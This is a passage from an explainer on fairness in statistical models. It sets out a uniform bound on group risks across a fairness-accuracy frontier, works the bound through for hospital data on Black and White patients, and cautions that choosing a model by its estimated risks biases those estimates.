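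### Choosing a point after seeing the estimates

Designers often want to compare models along the whole frontier before choosing one. Guarantees for a single weight chosen in advance don't cover this. Fallah and colleagues therefore prove a bound for all weights at once. With $d$ inputs, it says that the distance between the risks of the fitted model and those of its target is, with high probability, at most

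$$C\sum_{g}\left(\sqrt{\frac{d + \ln(8/\delta)}{n_g}} + \frac{d + \ln(8/\delta)}{n_g}\right),$$

where $\delta$ is the main part of the probability that the bound fails. The other part becomes tiny as the samples grow. Both groups' samples matter because the model at one end of the frontier depends only on group r's records, and the model at the other end only on group b's.

For the hospital data, with 149 inputs, 5,582 Black patients, 43,202 White patients and $\delta$ at 5%, the Black patients' term makes up about three quarters of the sum. Adding another 5,582 Black patients would lower the bound by about 24%, while adding another 43,202 White patients would lower it by about 7%. These percentages apply to a linear model of illness that meets the theorem's assumptions, not to the random forest.

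The constant $C$ depends on features of the population that the designer usually doesn't know, so the formula gives no usable margin of error. It also applies to the models' true risks, not the estimates a designer would plot. Someone who chooses the model with the best estimated risks will probably choose one whose estimates are too low by chance, and needs fresh records to find out how well it serves each group.
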